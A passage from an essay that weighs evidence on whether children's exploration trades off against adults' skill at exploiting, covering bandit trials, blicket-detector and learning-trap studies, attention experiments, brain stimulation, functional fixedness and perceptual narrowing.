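The Gittins index is also the best rule only for maximising total reward. Researchers running a clinical trial want to cure the patients in it, but they also want to find out which treatment is better. Villar and colleagues simulated trials with 148 patients and two treatments, with true success rates of 30% and 50%. They compared several ways of allocating patients, including equal randomisation and a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each treatment's estimated success rate.

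| Allocation | Average number of successes | Chance of detecting the better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59 | 81% |
| Uncertainty bonus | 66 | 80% |
| Gittins index | 70 | 36% |

On average, the index gave only 19 patients the worse treatment, which is good for the patients but leaves too little evidence for a reliable comparison. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that this kind of conflict is general. They consider a player who pulls arms n times and then recommends one. The player's cumulative regret is the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm, and the simple regret is how much worse the recommended arm is than the best one.

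Suppose that a strategy keeps cumulative regret below a constant times some function ε(n). Then, for any set of three or more arms that pay at different rates, none of them certain to pay, there is some order of the arms for which the expected simple regret is at least:

(Δ/2) × exp(−D × ε(n))

Here Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant. The smaller ε(n) is, the larger this minimum becomes. The best strategies for earning keep ε(n) down to the logarithm of n, and the minimum then shrinks only as a power of n. These strategies pull the inferior arms too rarely to estimate their payoffs reliably. Pulling every arm equally often makes the error in the recommendation shrink exponentially, which is eventually much faster. But Bubeck and colleagues found that with small or moderate numbers of pulls, strategies designed for earning can give the better recommendation.

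This result supports Gopnik's view better than the ordinary bandit problem does, because she thinks of childhood as a time for learning rather than collecting rewards. Even so, the conflict is over how to allocate a fixed number of pulls. A larger trial could produce both more cures and a more reliable comparison, and one statistician can master both designs and choose whichever suits the purpose. The simulated trade-off is also mild over part of its range. The uncertainty bonus produces seven more successes than equal randomisation and lowers the chance of detecting the better treatment by about one percentage point.

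### The evidence Gopnik needs

Gopnik's best remaining reply is that the features that make children good at learning, such as broad attention and brain connections that change easily, get in the way of skilled and focused action. People can't change these features from one choice to the next, the way they can change their decision noise. If she is right, someone who knew exactly when to explore might still be bad at exploring.

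The brain studies described so far don't establish that the capacities to explore and to exploit conflict. The abstract of a talk, *The explore/exploit dilemma in human reinforcement learning*, reports brain imaging that supports the idea that people explore by actively overriding a system for exploiting. This suggests that the two activities involve different parts of the brain, but both parts might improve together. The stimulation experiment by Zajkowski and colleagues is more informative because it changed one capacity directly. The stimulation reduced directed exploration, but people did not become detectably better at picking the higher-paying machine when they knew both equally well. This looks more like separate capacities than conflicting ones, though one experiment with a simple game can't settle this.

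To show a conflict, researchers would first have to measure how well people explore, not just how often. They could let people investigate a set of options without paying them for what they find, then score how accurately they identify the best one. In a separate test, they could tell people what each option pays and score how efficiently they collect the rewards. *Search as a simple take-the-best heuristic* describes an experiment that separates exploring from exploiting in roughly this way.

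If training people to explore made them worse at exploiting, or the reverse, even with plenty of time and a clear goal, that would be evidence that the two capacities conflict. Comparisons between children and adults also need a clear goal. If adults explore less than children but explore just as well when someone pays them to, their preference differs but they haven't lost the capacity.

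## Tasks on which young children outperform adults

Adults do better than children on almost every laboratory task, as Gopnik acknowledges. She thinks this is partly because experimenters nearly always give participants a goal, and adults are good at pursuing goals. But she and her colleagues have found a few tasks on which young children do better. These results are the most direct evidence that people get worse at something as they grow up. It is harder to tell whether adults have lost a capacity, because they also differ from children in what they know and want.

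### The blicket detector

In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues asked children and adults to work out the rule behind a toy machine that lit up and played music when someone put the right blocks on it. The experimenter, who secretly controlled the machine, told participants that these blocks were called "blickets" and looked no different from other blocks.

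Participants had to learn which blocks were blickets and what kind of rule the machine followed. Under a single-block rule, any one blicket turns the machine on, while a combination rule requires two at once. Adults tend to expect the single-block rule.

The experimenter first put three blocks, A, B and C, on the machine, alone and in pairs. In one condition, the machine came on whenever A or C was on it. In the other, it came on only when A and C were on it together. The experimenter then brought out three new blocks, D, E and F. D was tried alone three times and E once, and neither turned the machine on. D and F together turned it on twice.

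These last results fit either rule. Someone who expects the single-block rule should conclude that F is a blicket and D is not. Someone who expects the combination rule should conclude that both D and F are blickets and be unsure about E, since a single blicket would do nothing on its own.

The first experiment compared 32 four-year-olds with 138 undergraduates. After the combination training, 63% of the children called D a blicket the first time they played, compared with 22% of the adults.

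A child might give this answer without understanding the rule, so Lucas and colleagues ran a second experiment with 74 children, mostly aged four and five, and 82 undergraduates. They added a trial with D, E and F together, so the machine now came on in half of the trials with D and half of those with E. A child who only tracked how often the machine came on with each block would treat D and E alike. The table shows the share of participants who called each block a blicket.

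| Block | Children, combination training | Adults, combination training | Children, single-block training | Adults, single-block training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 92% | 25% | 32% | 11% |
| E | 68% | 11% | 28% | 11% |
| F | 88% | 71% | 80% | 82% |

After the combination training, children called D a blicket more often than E, which simple association can't explain. The experimenter also asked children and adults which blocks they would use to turn the machine on. Of the 25 children who had seen the combination training, 21 chose several blocks, compared with 10 of 28 adults, so the difference wasn't just that adults used the word "blicket" more strictly. No child chose several after the single-block training, so the children weren't just piling blocks on the machine.

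Lucas and colleagues then checked whether adults have unusual expectations about machines. They told 27 undergraduates a story in which certain flowers make a toy bear sneeze, and showed them the combination pattern. None classed the flower in D's position as a cause of sneezing. Most also said they would take away only flower F to stop the sneezing, but this is weak evidence of how they thought the flowers worked, because taking one away would also be enough if the bear sneezed only when two were present.

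The children's advantage extends beyond families near an American university. Adrienne Wente and colleagues repeated the task with low-income children and adults in Peru, and with low-income children in Head Start, a US preschool programme. Gopnik reports that the pattern held in both places. The Peruvian result is more useful because it includes adults, and it suggests that adults other than undergraduates also miss the combination rule.

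For these results to show a trade-off, children would have to be worse at something in return. The single-block condition is the obvious place to look, because the adults' expectation is correct there. The children's answers were less clear-cut in that condition, with 32% of them calling D a blicket compared with 11% of the adults. But there were only 25 children and 28 adults, and the difference was not statistically significant.

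The children also did not pay closer attention than the adults to all of the evidence. At the start of the second experiment, the experimenter showed everyone that only one block in five was a blicket. After the combination training, children were still much more likely than adults to say that a block they had never seen on the machine was a blicket. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have forgotten the demonstration or thought it irrelevant.

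### From preschool to adolescence

In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) gave the second version of the blicket task to 266 people aged 6 to 14 and combined the results with the earlier ones from four-year-olds and adults. After the combination training, 92% of four-year-olds called D a blicket, compared with 56% of children aged six to seven, 60% aged nine to eleven, 28% aged twelve to fourteen and 25% of adults.

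The answers therefore changed around the start of school and again around the start of adolescence, with little change in between. The first change also appeared when participants had to turn on the machine: 84% of the four-year-olds used several blocks, compared with 53% of the six- to seven-year-olds. The second change is less certain because it did not clearly appear on that measure.

Gopnik and colleagues also gave people a social task, in which two dolls could play on two slightly risky toys, such as a trampoline. In the situation condition, both dolls played on one toy and avoided the other, which suggests that something about the toys explains their behaviour. In the person condition, one doll played on both toys and the other avoided both, which suggests a trait such as bravery. In a third condition, each doll encountered only one toy, so the evidence favoured neither explanation.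 Participants then explained each doll's behaviour. Their explanations were scored from 0 to 2, with higher scores for referring more to the situation.

Western adults tend to explain behaviour by people's traits even when the situation explains it better. When the evidence favoured neither explanation, adults scored 0.38 and adolescents 0.24, while four-year-olds scored 0.93, close to an even split. The four-year-olds therefore had little bias to overcome when they gave the correct explanation in the situation condition.

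Adolescents aged 12 to 14 had the bias, but in the situation condition they gave more situation explanations than adults or six-year-olds. They did not differ reliably from the nine- to eleven-year-olds. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescents are especially open to new ideas about people, which would fit their habit of starting new fashions in music, dress and slang. However, 240 of the adults did the task online, so the setting might explain some of the gap between adolescents and adults.

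Together, the two tasks count against the idea that people become less flexible in general as they grow up. The 12- to 14-year-olds resembled adults on the machine task but were among the most flexible on the doll task. This supports Chalmers's objection about differences between domains.

### Different knowledge or a different way of learning?

Adults may do worse on these tasks because they have learned from long experience that most everyday causes work on their own, which gives them good reason to distrust a single odd demonstration. On this view, adults have the same capacity to learn from evidence as children do but start with different expectations. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas, 2015) offers this as one of two explanations. The other is that young minds are intrinsically more flexible and exploratory, and less efficient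 as a result.

Lucas and colleagues worked out the first explanation with a model of what learners expect before they see any evidence. The model relates the number of blickets on the machine, n, to the probability that it comes on:

1 / (1 + exp(−g(n − b)))

Here b sets how many blickets the machine needs and g sets how reliable it is. If g is 6 and b is 0.5, one blicket turns the machine on 95% of the time. If b is 1.5, one blicket works only 5% of the time and two work 95% of the time. The expectations that best matched the adults' answers had an average b of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, so the adults were nearly certain that one blicket would be enough. For children, the average was 1.2 and the variance 1.9, which allows for many kinds of machine.

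With these expectations, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with people's answers. This shows that a difference in expectations is enough to produce the results. But Lucas and colleagues chose the expectations to fit the answers, so the correlation doesn't rule out other differences.

Two people can learn equally well from the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose that each demonstration is ten times as likely under the combination rule as under the single-block rule. One learner first gives the combination rule a probability of 1 in 3, and another gives it 1 in 100. The last column of the table is for a third learner, who also starts at 1 in 100 but searches at a high temperature, which reduces the differences in probability between hypotheses, here by taking the square root of the odds.

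| Demonstrations seen | Weak expectation | Strong expectation | Strong expectation, hot search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 83% | 9% | 24% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 91% | 76% |

The first two learners both multiply their odds by ten after every demonstration, so they use evidence equally well. The second starts with lower odds, so it needs more demonstrations to reach the same confidence. The hot learner considers the combination rule sooner than the second learner but takes longer to become sure of it.

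Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether children have weak expectations or search at a high temperature. An experimenter could test this by repeating the demonstrations and recording how fast people's confidence rises. If children have weak expectations, they should quickly become very sure of the combination rule. If they search at a high temperature, they should be less sure than adults after many demonstrations, even though they were more sure at first.

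Extra memory or time would not remove the conflict between weak and strong expectations. The probabilities that a learner gives to different hypotheses must add up to 1, so a learner who expects unusual machines more must expect ordinary ones less. But this conflict is between being prepared for one kind of world and being prepared for another. The adults could presumably learn the combination rule if they saw enough of it, and after a few machines of this kind they might start to expect others like them. Their errors therefore need not mean that they have lost the capacity to learn such rules.

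Gopnik and colleagues argue that knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the adolescents favoured traits when they had no useful evidence but readily gave them up when the evidence went against them. However, the answers people give without evidence show which explanation they favour, not how firmly they hold it. If two people think a coin lands heads 80% of the time, one after 5 tosses and the other after 500, and the next ten tosses are all tails, the first person's proportion of heads falls to 27% and the second's only to 78%. Adolescents have had fewer years than adults to become sure about traits, so a difference in knowledge could still explain why they gave them up so readily.

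This reply does not explain why six-year-olds, who have had even less experience, moved less than the adolescents. We would have to add that people get better at reasoning from evidence during childhood while their expectations become more fixed, so flexibility peaks somewhere in the middle. That seems plausible and wouldn't require any conflict between capacities.

The knowledge explanation also predicts that children will become less flexible when they are given knowledge, and there is some evidence that they do. According to *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, children seem more flexible when they have no prior knowledge or explicit rules. For example, 7- to 11-year-olds who had watched a demonstration found fewer new ways to open a puzzle box that had several solutions. However, *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related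 Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* describes the evidence on how readily people of different ages switch between strategies by choice as conflicting, probably because the tasks and populations differ so much.

### The learning trap

In the blicket task, the experimenter decides what everyone sees. When people gather their own evidence, adults can also miss a rule because they never see the cases that would reveal it. Liquin and Gopnik (2021) studied this with another machine in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*. Participants chose whether to put each block on the machine. Blocks called zaffs earned a reward, and the rest brought a penalty. Participants who left a block off the machine learned nothing about it.

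Each block was black or white, and spotted or striped. Only one combination, such as white with stripes, led to a loss. Someone who tries a white striped block and loses may conclude that all white blocks are bad. They then avoid white spotted blocks, which would have earned a reward, and so never find out that they were wrong. Liquin and Gopnik call this a learning trap, a term they take from earlier research on adults.

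Suppose there are four blocks of each kind, and a zaff wins one point while any other block loses one. A person who knows the rule earns 12 points by trying everything except the white striped blocks. A person in the trap tries only the black blocks and earns 8. Someone who keeps trying every block has all the evidence but also earns 8, and would earn only 4 if each bad block lost two points. Exploring raises the score here only if the explorer later uses what they learned.

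In the first study, 42 adults recruited online fell into the trap. The second study, with a planned sample of 64, found that four- to seven-year-olds explored more than adults and were more likely to learn the real rule. To explain the difference, Liquin and Gopnik asked whether children draw different conclusions from a loss, or draw the same conclusions but are more willing to risk another loss.

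The third study supports the second explanation. After a costly block, children and adults both predicted that a similar block would be costly too, but children were more likely to try it anyway. In the fourth study, when each group received the sort of evidence that the other usually gathers, children learned like adults and adults learned like children. The children also used what they had learned to earn more, though less efficiently than adults.

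This is good evidence that adults can learn the rule. They don't learn it on their own because they are less willing to accept losses to get information. So the learning-trap result mostly reflects a preference. The blicket result has a different explanation, because adults in that experiment saw exactly what children saw and still drew a different conclusion. The two experiments probably don't measure the same thing, although they are often cited together as evidence that children explore more.

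Children aged 5 to 12 were also more likely than adults to notice when the payoffs in a bandit game changed, according to 2019 research by Sumner and colleagues that Liquin and Gopnik cite. A player who always chooses the arm that has had the best payoffs so far can't find out that another arm has improved. How much this matters depends on how often the world changes, and in a stable game the children's extra checking only reduces their rewards.

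Some of this checking may be hard for young children to avoid. Dahmani, Amir and Gopnik note in *Beyond Rewards* that American children aged three to eight explore uncertain options at very high rates, even when doing so earns them fewer rewards and someone has explicitly told them to seek rewards. Adults explore much less. Perhaps the children care more about finding out about the options than about following the instruction. But if they understood the goal and couldn't keep to it, they are worse than adults at exploiting known rewards and don't merely prefer to explore.

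Poor memory could have a similar effect. An Ohio State University study described in Neuroscience News' *Children's Curiosity or Memory Gaps* raises the possibility that children keep gathering information they don't need because their working memory is immature. A child who is unsure what the last block did has a reason to try it again. Exploration would then be a side effect of immature memory, though it would sometimes help the child.

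### Noise, curiosity and generalisation

Gopnik has suggested that children search at a high "temperature" that falls with age. If so, their choices should be more random than adults' choices. But people who try many options may instead be exploring in a directed way, or may not realise that they can use the result of one option to predict others. Counting how many options someone tries can't distinguish between these explanations.

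Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, separated them using data from 281 people aged 5 to 55. In each round, participants had 25 choices to collect as much reward as possible from a grid of 64 hidden tiles. They could open a new tile or return to an old one. Neighbouring tiles tended to have similar rewards, so a good tile suggested there were others nearby.

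The researchers fitted a model with three adjustable quantities. Two of them, an uncertainty bonus for directed exploration and a decision temperature for random exploration, work much as in the slot-machine game. The third is generalisation, λ, which sets how much a person infers about one tile from another at distance d:

similarity = exp(−d² / (2λ²))

If λ is 1, the similarity is 0.61 for the next tile and 0.14 for a tile two steps away. If λ is 0.5, the similarity is 0.14 for the next tile. A person with a low λ has to open many more tiles to learn about the same area, and so may look adventurous.

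Random exploration fell quickly until about age eight and directed exploration until about nine, while generalisation rose quickly until about thirteen. All three then levelled off. The last age could be anywhere from about eight to twenty. Children therefore become less random as they grow, as the cooling account predicts, but they also become less drawn to uncertain options and better at seeing what one result implies about another.

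Eric Schulz and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that children and adults differed in more than noise. As Liquin and Gopnik summarise the findings, children aged 7 to 11 used more directed exploration than adults and generalised less from options they had tried to new ones. Giron and colleagues included 79 people from that research in their data, so their results are not a fully independent confirmation.

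The best tile a person finds on the grid is also a rough measure of how well they explore. The youngest children opened the most new tiles, but older participants opened fewer and found better ones. Average reward also rose with age, with a correlation of 0.51. Giron and colleagues conclude that people get better at both exploring and exploiting as they grow up. This is a serious problem for the idea that they give up one capacity to gain the other.

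The task favours adults in one respect, because its neighbouring tiles are alike and generalising from one to the next is a good strategy. In the learning trap, people do worse when they generalise too far, and there the children found the rule more often. It would be useful to test the same people on grids in which neighbours are alike and grids in which they aren't. If young children found better tiles than adults on the second kind, their weak generalisation would be an advantage there. The result might still only mean that adults expect neighbours to be alike, in which case a few rounds of practice should correct them.

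Other evidence suggests that people get better at judging when exploration is worthwhile. Liquin and Gopnik cite a 2017 study by Somerville and colleagues, which found that it is not until late adolescence that people direct their exploration according to whether the information will be useful for later choices. Young adolescents did this less than adults. In at least this sense, a person who explores a lot regardless of whether the information is useful is less skilled at exploring.

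Giron and colleagues propose a different version of the cooling idea, in which development is a search for good settings of the three quantities, with large changes at first and smaller ones later. To test this, they estimated how much reward a million combinations of settings would earn on the grid, then started several search algorithms from the settings of the five- and six-year-olds. The algorithm that found the best settings also came closest to matching how people's settings change with age, at least until adolescence. None of the algorithms reliably did better than adults aged 25 to 55.

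The version proposed by Giron and colleagues supports Gopnik's view less than it seems to. She considers a child's high temperature an advantage, but in their version the child's settings can simply be bad ones that experience has yet to improve. They caution that settings that are poor for one game may still suit a child who has the whole world to learn about. Their model also predicted the youngest children's choices less well, so it may have missed some of what those children were doing.

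The data come from people of different ages, not from the same people over time, so we can't tell whether the children who explored most became the best or worst exploiters. The blicket, doll and learning-trap studies have the same limitation.

Gopnik notes that children, like other young primates, are worse than adults at making useful new tools, even though younger children are better at imagining new uses for an existing tool. Making a new tool requires thinking of alternatives, working out which of them might work and then building one. Adults may think of fewer unusual alternatives and still invent more, because they are much better at the other two steps.

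## What attention, self-control and expertise cost

As people grow up, they get better at focusing and at resisting impulses, and some become experts through long practice. Psychologists have reported a loss that accompanies each of these gains, but this supports Gopnik's argument only if the gain causes the loss. Someone who moves abroad may learn a new language and forget the old one, but if the old one fades because nobody nearby speaks it, learning the new one didn't cause the loss, and regular phone calls home might preserve both. A group may also do worse on a task because its members have changed strategy, though they could still do it the old way, or because the task suits another group better.

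### Attention

Plebanek and Sloutsky (2017), in *Costs of Selective Attention*, gave two tasks to 34 children aged four to five and 35 adults. In the shapes task, a red shape and a green shape appeared on a screen, one on top of the other, and participants had to watch only one of the colours. The shapes disappeared briefly, another pair appeared, and participants said whether the shapes were the same as before. In the creatures task, participants looked for one feature on drawings of invented animals, such as an X on the body. A memory test then included features that nobody had mentioned, such as the tail. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children Notice Information That Adults Miss* gives the results:

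| What participants noticed or remembered | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the shape they had to watch | 86% | 94% |
| A change in the other shape | 77% | 63% |
| Features of the creatures they had not searched for | 72% | 59% |

A habit of answering "changed" can't explain the results for the shapes, because it would have raised the children's scores in both of the first two rows.

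The shapes task looks like a trade-off over a limited supply of attention, but the creatures task fits that description less well. Children remembered the features they had searched for as well as adults did, and they remembered the other features better. If looking at the tail had taken much attention away from the X, the children should have remembered the X less well. They were somewhat less accurate at finding it, and the extra looking may have been the reason. But the adults probably had attention to spare and saw no reason to look at the tails.

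Sloutsky says that adults would notice and remember the ignored information well if someone told them to attend to everything. Marlie Tandoc and colleagues tested something close to this in *Directing Attention Shapes Learning in Adults but Not Children*. Children aged seven to nine and adults looked at drawings of common objects. In one experiment, participants had to attend to the drawings. In another, different participants had to watch for repeats among shapes laid over the drawings. Everyone then tried to identify the drawings from fragments.

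The children showed better learning than the adults when the drawings were irrelevant, though only in the first half of the test. The adults did better when the task was about the drawings, while the instructions made little difference to the children. Adults therefore seem able to take in at least as much as children, but they do so mainly when they think it matters. This is a difference in strategy, and the adults' abilities are more useful because they can focus or not as the task requires.

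*How Much Do You Remember When It's up to You* (2026) measured how much children could remember separately from how much they chose to. From around 5.8 years of age, children consulted a shopping list more and remembered less of it when it became easier to consult. A low memory score can therefore mean that someone didn't bother to remember, which is a problem for any test of information that participants had no reason to remember.

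On some tasks, adults are also more likely than children to notice things they aren't looking for. In *I can see clearly now*, Remington, Cartwright-Finch and Lavie (2014) asked visitors to London's Science Museum which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the seventh trial, a small square also appeared, and the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything new. The square was noticed by 7 of 40 children aged seven to eight, 20 of 40 aged eleven to twelve, and 27 of 32 adults. Everyone in these counts saw the square when the experimenter repeated the trial and told them to look for it, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the difference.

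Remington and colleagues think that people perceive irrelevant things with whatever capacity the main task leaves over, and that adults have more capacity than children. In support of this, children missed the square more often when the two arms were closer in length, but adults did not.

These findings are compatible with those of Plebanek and Sloutsky. Comparing a pair of shapes may leave a four-year-old with spare attention, which the child doesn't withhold from the irrelevant shape. Judging a cross that is visible for about a tenth of a second may take all of a child's attention. On this reading, adults' trade-off curve lies farther out than children's, but adults often choose a point near its focused end. The two experiments also used children of different ages, so giving both tasks to the same children would help test this reading.

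A more direct test is to reduce adults' working memory and see what happens to their attention. Wan did this in *A Causal Link between Working Memory Capacity and Attention Distribution*, in two experiments where 155 adults had to monitor a series of digits while learning new categories. *Kids’ brains are built for distraction. Sometimes that’s a good thing* (2026), Ohio State University's article on a new review by Sloutsky and colleagues, describes similar work in which adults played a decision-making game while reporting every time two odd numbers came in a row. They gave up their usual strategies, explored more broadly and spread their attention almost exactly as five-year-olds do.

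Unlike comparisons between age groups, this is evidence about causes. It suggests that broad attention results from a working memory too busy or too small to hold a plan, rather than from a special capacity that adults have lost. But broad attention isn't an advantage in itself, so the result would show a trade-off only if the overloaded adults also learned something useful that other adults missed.

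Broad attention is most likely to be useful when the world changes. In *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning*, Stein and Pollak (2026) studied whether children attend to fewer cues as they get older when working out what other people feel. As background, they describe a task in which four-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults sorted aliens into two species. One feature identified the species perfectly, and the others were moderately reliable.

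Suppose there are five less reliable features, each of which points to the right species 80% of the time, independently of the rest. Someone who uses only the perfect feature is right every time. Someone who ignores it and goes with the majority of the other five is right 94% of the time, six percentage points less. If the perfect feature then stops predicting the species, the second person still scores 94%, but the first drops to 50%, 44 points lower, and has to start learning about the features they had ignored.

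Adults do seem to have this difficulty. Ohio State University's *New study finds "children notice everything"* (2019) reports that four- and five-year-olds could apply all the information they had to changed circumstances, while adults struggled. Sloutsky calls this "learned inattention", meaning that adults stop attending to what they have found irrelevant. Focusing has this drawback because people can't go back and notice what they ignored. But the drawback comes from having focused on that occasion, and an adult who expected the change could have watched everything from the start.

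### Self-control and the prefrontal cortex

Gopnik sees the development of attention as part of a broader trade-off, in which the brain loses plasticity, the readiness of its connections to change, and gains executive control. Young brains make many more new connections between neurons than adult brains do. With age, some connections become stronger and others disappear. Over the same years, the prefrontal cortex gains control over other brain areas. But unrelated changes can also coincide in childhood, such as losing milk teeth and improving self-control, so the timing alone doesn't show that gaining control reduces plasticity.

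Gopnik cites a more relevant animal finding, from monkeys learning a pattern of sounds or touches. The brains of juveniles change whether or not the pattern matters to their goals, while the brains of older monkeys change only if it does. The older monkeys can still learn the pattern when they need it, much like Tandoc's adults with the drawings.

In *Cognition Without Control* (2009), Sharon Thompson-Schill, Michael Ramscar and Evangelia Chrysikou argued that the prefrontal cortex filters information and responses to suit a person's current goal, which helps people perform a task but can hinder learning. One of their examples is a guessing game in which a prize might be on the left 75% of the time and on the right 25%, in random order. Very young children tend to choose the left every time, so they win 75% of the time. Adults tend to choose the left about 75% of the time and the right otherwise.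 They are right in 75% of their left guesses and 25% of their right guesses, so they win only about 62.5% of the time.

On this account, adults do worse because they have enough control to override the obvious response. They may be looking for a pattern in the sequence, which would be a good strategy if there were one. David Shanks and colleagues found in 2002 that many adults settle on the better option when they have money at stake, good feedback and long practice, so adults haven't lost the capacity to play well. The example also fits poorly with Gopnik's account of childhood, because a child who always picks the likelier side is exploiting, while the adults keep trying the alternative.

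If control suppresses unusual ideas, weakening it should lead to more of them. Chrysikou and colleagues tested this by passing a small electric current through the scalp to inhibit part of the left prefrontal cortex while people thought of uses for everyday objects. In their early work, inhibition helped people think of uncommon uses, such as a belt as a tourniquet, but had no effect on common ones.

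Chrysikou, Morrow and colleagues then ran four larger experiments with 246 people in total (*Augmenting ideational fluency in a creativity task*, 2021). Each person saw pictures of 60 objects and gave either a common or an uncommon use for each. Some people received sham stimulation, in which the current stopped after 90 seconds.

| Stimulation | Effect on uncommon uses |
|---|---|
| Inhibiting the left prefrontal area | Faster answers, but no more original |
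| Inhibiting the right prefrontal area | None |
| Exciting either prefrontal area | None |
| Inhibiting one side while exciting the other | None |
| Exciting either side of the visual cortex | None |

Inhibiting the left side again sped up answers, but the evidence is thin. The experiment that found the effect split 60 people into six groups of about ten. People who received left-sided inhibition also left fewer objects unanswered than the sham group, but stimulation had no significant effect on this measure in the overall analysis. Inhibiting the left side while exciting the right had no detectable effect, although Chrysikou and colleagues had expected it to work even better. The replication also came from the laboratory that reported the original effect. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues, which Chrysikou and colleagues cite, found no evidence that a single session of this kind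 of stimulation affects cognition in healthy people.

Even if the effect is real, the experiment didn't show a trade-off, because it found no loss in another ability. People who received left-sided inhibition were no slower to name common uses and no worse at repeating strings of digits. Chrysikou and colleagues chose the digit test because it relies on a different part of the prefrontal cortex. It could therefore show that stimulation had no general effect, but it was poorly suited to detecting a loss of control. A better test would add a task that needs the inhibited area, such as choosing among several competing answers, and check whether people got worse at it as they got faster at naming uncommon uses. An effect that appears within minutes would also suggest that adults can still produce unusual ideas but that something holds them back.

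### Familiar tools

Functional fixedness is the difficulty of seeing a new use for an object that already has a familiar use. In the best-known demonstration, by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people have to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. People find this solution more easily if the tacks are beside the box than if they are in it.

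Tim German and Margaret Defeyter gave children aged five to seven a similar problem in *Immunity to Functional Fixedness in Young Children* (2000). The children had to help a toy character reach a high shelf by using a box as something to stand on. For some children the box started out full of other objects, which drew attention to its use as a container. This slowed down the six- and seven-year-olds but not the five-year-olds.

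The older children did the same task with and without the reminder, so a general difference in skill or motivation between the ages would not explain why the reminder slowed only the older ones. German and Defeyter think older children have come to see an object as being for a particular purpose, usually the one its designer intended. The five-year-olds have less of this knowledge, so the reminder affects them less.

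Knowing that a box is a container helps a child predict where to find things and how other people will use the box, but it also makes the child slower to see that the box could be a step. This is an early commitment like that of the drivers described above, and it resembles the adults' strong expectations about the blicket machine. But the older children could still use a box as a step, and a hint would presumably remove most of the delay. For stronger evidence of a trade-off, an experimenter could teach some five-year-olds the purpose of a new tool, then test whether they became quicker at its ordinary use and slower to find another.

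People can develop functional fixedness without living among many specialised objects. In 2005, German and Clark Barrett found it among adolescents and young adults of the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon who had relatively few manufactured tools. This makes it less likely that fixedness is merely a habit of industrial societies, but it doesn't show whether age or knowledge produces it.

### Speech sounds, faces and grammar

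Babies can hear some differences between speech sounds that adults around them can't. Janet Werker and Richard Tees (1984) tested babies from English-speaking homes on pairs of consonants from Hindi and from Nthlakampx, an Indigenous language of British Columbia. They taught the babies to turn their heads when a repeated sound changed. Most babies aged six to eight months noticed the changes, but few aged ten to twelve months did. Babies of about that age from Hindi- or Nthlakampx-speaking homes still noticed them.

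Something similar happens with faces. Olivier Pascalis, Michelle de Haan and Charles Nelson (2002) showed people a face, then showed it again beside a new one, and measured whether they looked longer at the new face. Six-month-olds could tell one human face from another and one monkey face from another, but nine-month-olds and adults did so only with human faces.

The simplest explanation for both findings is disuse, since these babies rarely heard Hindi or met monkeys. Practice prevents much of the loss. Pascalis and colleagues reported in 2005 that babies who looked at pictures of monkey faces at home between six and nine months could still tell new monkey faces apart at nine months. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues found in 2003 that American babies who played with Mandarin speakers over 12 sessions could still distinguish two similar Mandarin sounds. Bilingual children also learn the sounds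 of both their languages, which would be hard if learning one set required losing the other.

Disuse doesn't explain everything. Catherine Best and colleagues found in 1988 that English-speaking adults could easily tell Zulu clicks apart, although they had hardly ever heard them in speech. Clicks don't sound like any English consonant. The foreign sounds that people lose the ability to tell apart tend to resemble one of their own, which suggests that learning the native sound interferes with hearing the difference.

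This is plausibly because recognising a word from many different speakers requires ignoring differences in sound that don't change its meaning. An English speaker who treats two kinds of "t" as the same will recognise English words more easily but find Hindi harder. Kuhl and colleagues reported in 2005 that seven-month-olds who were better at telling native sounds apart tended to be worse with foreign ones, and that the babies who were better with native sounds later developed language faster. The negative correlation between babies is notable because differences in general ability often hide trade-offs. But the study was small, and some babies may have been further along in learning their language.

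The loss is also only partial. Werker and Tees found that English-speaking adults could hear some of the lost contrasts when the sounds came close together or when the experimenters removed the parts that made them sound like speech. The ears and much of the auditory system still register the difference, but adults don't normally use it when listening to language. So narrowing is decent evidence of an early commitment that makes some later learning harder. It is weaker evidence that a mind can't be good at the sounds of two languages, because bilingual children manage it.

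Children tend to end up with a better command of a language's grammar than people who start as adults, although adults have better memories. In 1990, Elissa Newport suggested that children succeed partly because their memories are worse. Suppose a foreign word has three parts, each with its own meaning, and the learner doesn't know which part goes with which meaning. There are seven ways to choose one or more of the parts and seven ways to choose one or more of the meanings, so a learner who remembers the whole word has 49 possible pairings to consider. A learner who can hold only one part and one meaning at a time has nine, including the correct ones.

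It isn't clear that limited memory helps learning. Jeffrey Elman (1993) reported that a small artificial neural network learned a complicated grammar only if it began with simple sentences or a limited memory. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) could not reproduce this advantage in similar networks, which generally learned best when trained on the full language from the start. If limited memory does help, this case would be the strongest support here for Gopnik's claim about the nature of the conflict, because extra memory would cause the problem instead of relieving it.

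The timing may not fit Newport's idea either. Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker (2018) analysed an online grammar test taken by about 670,000 people and estimated that the ability to learn grammar doesn't start to decline until about age 17. By then memory is far better than a five-year-old's, so a small memory can't be what keeps the ability high. Frans van der Slik and colleagues later reanalysed the data, disputed the estimate and found a steadier decline for some groups of learners, which would be easier to reconcile with Newport's idea.

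Adults who start a language late also tend to have less time to practise, and they already know another grammar. Even if their larger memory does hinder learning, they could in principle study short pieces of the language first, so the handicap need not be permanent.

### London taxi drivers

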